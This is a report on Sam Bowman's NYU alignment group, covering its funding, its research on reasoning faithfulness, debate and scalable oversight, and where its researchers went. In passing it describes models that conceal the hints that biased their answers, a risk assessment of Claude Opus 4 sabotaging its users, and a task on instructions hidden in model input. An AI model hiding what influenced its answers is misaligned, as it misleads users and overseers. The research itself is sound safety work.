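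The training nearly removed the bias it targeted and reduced the other eight by an average of 37%, compared with 12% for the control training. This is useful because developers cannot list every bias in advance. Accuracy on neutral prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%.

However, the method makes reasoning more faithful by weakening the hidden influence, and does not make the model admit to it. When a user's suggestion still biased an answer after training, the model never mentioned the suggestion. The method also needs an unbiased version of the prompt, which is impossible when the bias comes from the order of the options, since they must come in some order. Training also did not make the model more consistent when the researchers reworded a question.

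Several institutions share credit for the paper. Turpin, its contact, was at NYU, while Chua and Rees worked elsewhere. The MATS training programme for alignment researchers, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR AI paid for some of the authors' work. Chua and colleagues also thank Open Philanthropy and the Schmidts for supporting Bowman, along with the NSF.

Newer reasoning models write a long private draft before the answer that users see. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which models received hints about the answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its drafts but in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged it in 97.8% of its drafts and 5.3% of its answers. A developer who can read the drafts may therefore learn much more than a user who sees only the answer.

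These percentages come from a keyword search, so they are rough. In the same study, two automatic ways of judging faithfulness gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, a difference large enough to change how worrying the result looks. Hints that put social pressure on the model produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking a rule.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The experiments used hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" a certain option, and considered only cases where the model switched to that option. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models, but the objection still applies to any study that counts mentions. Chua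 and colleagues partly avoid it by defining an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people predict what the model will do on similar questions. By that definition, the explanations of the oil spill are unfaithful whether or not they mention the prompt.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Bowman and Perez also helped run a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers chose 11 winners from 99 submissions (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). In one winning task, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an average loss of $46.70, but he happens to win. In all the worked examples given to the models, good bets had won and bad bets had lost. Larger models learned to judge by the outcome, while smaller ones only guessed.

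The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000 and second prizes of $20,000, but awarded neither because no task showed serious enough real-world consequences. The 11 winners each received a third prize of $5,000.

Many of the trends did not last. McKenzie and colleagues report that results on seven of the 11 tasks began to improve again with the largest version of Google's PaLM, and that GPT-4 answered every question about bets correctly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) adds that the largest model often still did no better than the smallest. One task showed the reverse pattern, with models first becoming better at ignoring instructions hidden in the text they were given, then worse. The contest therefore did more to show that trends in small models do not reliably predict results in larger ones than to find lasting weaknesses. Chua's team later used the task about bets as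 one of its nine biases.

Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. FAR AI handled the funding applications and payments, which suggests this money was separate from Bowman's grants. The organisers came from NYU, FAR AI and other institutions, and they also thank Open Philanthropy, the Schmidts and the NSF for supporting the research.

### Asking the field what it believed

In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, the group surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), Bowman's field. The survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), ran on NYU's survey system and asked people for their opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Although 480 people completed it, the results cover only the 327 who had published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

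Among those who took a side, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have accepted milder wording. Calling a catastrophe plausible is a much weaker claim than expecting one, though, and 87% thought their field would do good overall in the future.

The guesses showed that researchers misjudged their colleagues' views. They expected 47% to believe that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. On average, they guessed that 65% thought the field cared too much about benchmark scores, but 88% did. Bowman and George Dahl had criticised this focus on scores in 2021.

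About 5% of the researchers who qualified took the survey, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. Many had heard of the survey on Twitter. The 36% is therefore an uncertain estimate of what the whole field thought, but it did show that concern about catastrophe extended beyond a few alignment researchers.

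## Bowman's move to Anthropic and the paths of the group's researchers

Bowman went on leave from NYU in the summer of 2022, a few months after Open Philanthropy awarded the main grant, and has worked at Anthropic ever since. His students and staff continued the experiments in New York, and he kept advising them. The group produced its best-known work, including GPQA and the 2023 debate study, while he was spending most of his time at Anthropic.

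### A sabbatical that became long-term leave

Bowman had already announced the Anthropic position in his May 2022 job advertisement, *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*. He wrote that he would be less hands-on "next year than in future years", which suggests that he expected to come back. In his founding post on the NYU website, he described himself as on sabbatical at Anthropic. AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?* dates the sabbatical to the 2022–23 academic year. It is unclear whether Bowman had told Open Philanthropy about the position before it made the award in April.

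Bowman's leave then grew longer. On his NYU page, he put a question mark in place of an end date and wrote that he would be away "through at least 2025". He was still advising research at NYU but had stopped accepting new students. On a newer personal site, he calls the absence long-term and says he led the group from 2022 to 2024. His biography in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU", although he remains an associate professor there.

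Bowman's decision to stop taking students mattered more to the group than the change in his title. In the founding post, he had hoped to hire another couple of PhD students in the next round of applications and more junior researchers the year after. Now new researchers could join only through other professors or as short-term staff. The NYU Alignment Research Group advertised one such staff job in early 2023, a renewable one-year position leading or overseeing several projects. Candidates needed four years of published research and mentoring experience, so the new recruit could take over some of the supervision that Bowman had less time for.

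At Anthropic, Bowman leads a research group on AI alignment and welfare that focuses particularly on evaluation (MATS, *Sam Bowman*). One of its larger projects examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the people using it. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The team chose nine representative ways in which a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm and assessed the risk from each. Studying a real deployment revealed practical constraints that earlier exercises with imaginary systems had missed. A university group could hardly have done this work, because it depended on knowing how Anthropic runs and monitors its models.

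### What moved with him

Bowman's first major oversight study at Anthropic was on sandwiching, one of the subjects he had planned to study at NYU. Cotra had proposed the design in 2021, but nobody had tested it. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues hired ten people through the data company Surge AI. Five answered questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for each story and question. The other five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions.

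Each person answered 100 questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot, and then a different 100 without it. The chatbot had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Participants could question it however they liked and restart the conversation whenever they suspected it was defending an earlier mistake.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
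| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined answer of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert level, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the chatbot together did about ten points better than the chatbot alone, even though the people knew less than the chatbot. The participants' notes help explain why. On MMLU, they learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic, and some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time to expose contradictions. On QuALITY, they mostly asked for quotations and checked them against the story. This fits the first NYU debate experiment, in which quotations seemed to help judges but arguments did not.

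To combine the answers, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave to each option. Someone who chose an option with 42% confidence counted as giving about 19% to each of the other three. Suppose that three people choose A with 42% confidence and the fourth chooses B with 99%. The products are

- for A: 0.42³ × 0.0033 ≈ 0.0002;
- for B: 0.193³ × 0.99 ≈ 0.0071.

B wins easily, so one person who is certain can outvote three who are hesitant. This helps when confidence reflects knowledge, but the participants were often too confident. When their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, they were right on only 88% of the QuALITY questions and 81% of the MMLU questions.

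The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after every question. The researchers removed the best participant from each task, because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help and did not need the chatbot. This left four people per task, enough to show that such experiments were practical but too few to estimate the benefit reliably. Bowman and colleagues did not consider plain conversation reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

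Bowman led the study, and almost all the other authors worked at Anthropic or Surge AI. NYU contributed the QuALITY dataset, Bowman's experience, and some advice from Michael, whom the authors thank.

The two institutions worked together more closely on debate. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, an Anthropic researcher described experiments based on an agenda "developed at NYU and Anthropic", which Bowman and Tamera Lanham had written up in a joint draft. They wanted debaters and judges to learn the rules of good argument through practice instead of following a fixed structure. A debate could also end undecided when neither side had made a clear case, an option Bowman had hoped for after the first NYU experiment.

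The Anthropic team used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Versions of Claude 2 each wrote one argument for an assigned answer, without seeing the opposing argument. The debaters' rewards came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

reward for A's debater = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

reward for B's debater = ℓ_B − ℓ_A

Here ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the judge's scores for the two answers, and their difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If the judge is 75% confident in A, the odds are three to one, so A's debater receives about 1.1 points and B's loses the same amount. At 95% confidence, the reward and penalty rise to about 2.9. Neither debater's reward depends on which answer is correct, but the team used the correct answers to train the judge.

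During 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge, given only the question and the two options, stayed at about 67%, so the benefit of reading the arguments grew from about six points to nearly eleven. Because 67% is well above chance, much of the first judge's accuracy came from the questions themselves rather than the debate. The judge did not become clearly more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, though Arnesen and colleagues at NYU found a four-point improvement of this kind the next year.

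The Anthropic researcher thanked Michael, Rein, Arnesen and Salsabila Mahdi of the NYU group for help or feedback. Bowman's move thus led to a test of the group's ideas on Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic got advice from people whom Open Philanthropy and other funders were supporting.

### Where the researchers went

Most of the NYU researchers whose later jobs are known stayed in AI safety or closely related work, but they did not follow Bowman to Anthropic.

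| Researcher | Role at NYU | Main work there | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Michael | Research scientist | 2023 debate study | AI safety and evaluation at Meta |
| David Rein | Researcher | GPQA | Researcher at METR |
| Miles Turpin | Researcher | Study of unfaithful reasoning | Research scientist at Scale AI (2025) |
| Jacob Pfau | PhD student of Bowman and He He | Whether models generalise honestly | Founding team of Resolution |
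| Richard Yuanzhe Pang | PhD student of He He and Kyunghyun Cho | QuALITY and GPQA | Research scientist at Meta |

Michael came closest to continuing the group's work directly. In *Julian Michael*, from the NYU Center for Data Science, he described his interest in debate as a way to train and evaluate models. He later headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. He now works on safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta. Turpin also joined the Scale AI lab.

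Rein works at METR, a nonprofit founded by Beth Barnes that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Barnes had commented on the NYU group's first debate experiment. In episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Rein discussed METR's "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Asked in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* when he had realised that existing ways of testing AI were inadequate, Rein said the realisation came mainly from thinking about scalable oversight, the NYU group's central subject. This is good evidence that the subject shaped his career, but not that he would have missed the subject without the grant.

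Pfau went from NYU to work on the theory of debate. NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* describes him as a PhD student under Bowman and He He, looking for cases in which language models fail to generalise honestly. He then joined the UK AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed debate, was chief scientist. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

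In 2026, Irving, Pfau and five others founded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments and plans to have AI systems do much of the research. Debate is one of its subjects. Its only initial funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about eleven times the original 2022 pool. Bowman's grant deserves little credit for this, because Pfau is one of seven founders and Irving was working on debate years before the NYU group existed.

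Several people in the group had other supervisors, and Bowman's funding may have had little to do with their training. Pang was a student of He He and Cho. Shi Feng, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, was a postdoc whom He He and Bowman advised together. The case is clearer for Ethan Perez, Bowman's co-author on the study of unfaithful reasoning, who was working on alignment before the 2022 award. He was a final-year PhD student at NYU when he advertised for research interns to start in early 2022, and by that November he was at Anthropic, helping with the sandwiching study.

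The table leaves out four important contributors whose current jobs are unconfirmed: Alicia Parrish, Salsabila Mahdi, Asa Cooper Stickland and Samuel Arnesen. It therefore cannot be used to calculate the share of the group that stayed in safety research. People with prominent jobs in the field are also the easiest to trace, which probably makes the group's record look better than it is.

### What remains at NYU

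The group still exists, at least in name. In July 2026, Microsoft chose it for its External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities that study AI safety and security, and gave it $25,000 to spend as it wished. At the lowest salary the group advertised in 2023, this would pay one researcher for a little over three months.

When it announced the gift, NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren, another NYU computer scientist, as the group's leaders. This seems to conflict with Bowman's own account, which dates his time running the group to 2022–24. He may have kept a formal title afterward, since an archived copy of his website lists him as one of the group's principal investigators when he was already leading a research division at Anthropic. NYU may also have relied on an old description, since its announcement describes the group's research in almost the same words as the NYU Alignment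 Research Group's own page, which lists no members.

He He and Ren are the two named leaders who are not on leave. A small gift to a group with an absent co-leader is far less than the research centre Bowman had planned.

### Training ground or subsidy?

Given Bowman's move to Anthropic, one could credit Open Philanthropy with helping to train people who now do safety research at companies and nonprofits. One could also object that it gave charitable money to build an academic centre, alongside public money from the NSF, and a private company got the benefit.

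Bowman's account of what alignment research lacked supports the favourable view. In a comment on LessWrong, he argued that most of the work, and especially the jobs hardest to fill, depended much more on practical research skills than on exceptional intelligence. He wrote that, after about eight years of training researchers, he would almost always choose someone in the top tenth for two or three of these skills over an Olympiad star who was only fairly good at them. People can learn such skills by running experiments with experienced colleagues, as they could in the NYU group.

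However, the group preferred recruits who were already interested in the subject. In the first job advertisement, Bowman looked for people with some record of alignment-relevant work, and the 2023 post required familiarity with alignment research. Many of these recruits might have found other safety jobs. If, for illustration, time at NYU raised the chance of a safety career from 60% to 80% for each of five researchers, the expected gain would be one extra safety researcher rather than five.

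The strongest point in the unfavourable view is the loss of Bowman himself. He was a tenured professor known in his field for his benchmarks, and he thought "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern about AI were increasingly putting academics off. He was unusually well placed to present that case better and to train PhD students who took it seriously. A colleague with less standing in the field could not easily replace him.

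The claim that the grant supplied Anthropic with staff and ideas is much weaker. Bowman had arranged his position there by May 2022, before the grant could have produced any results, so the company almost certainly did not hire him because of it. For the same reason, the grant deserves little credit for his work there since. None of the five researchers in the table is known to have joined the company. Anthropic did gain ideas and advice from NYU, but it published the sandwiching study and the debate update, so other researchers could use them too.

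How much the public lost also depends on whether safety research is more useful inside companies or outside them. Bowman wrote in the founding post that academics often based their claims about language models on older or smaller systems they could run on university computers. At Anthropic, he could study the company's newest models. Resolution's founders accept that some problems are best tackled inside the companies, but chose to stay independent. They want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles, and they think the companies' safety teams are working on too few ideas. NYU could have offered the same independence, though with far less computing power.

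More money might not have kept the original plan going. In 2022, someone suggested setting up a New York organisation to recruit for Bowman's group and help with logistics. He replied that his lab was "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support for now". He did not name the bottleneck, but it could plausibly have been his own time, given his job at Anthropic. His reply suggests that a larger grant would have achieved little unless it also brought him back or paid for another senior researcher to lead the group. It is not evidence that the first grant was unnecessary, because he was discussing help beyond what the group already had.
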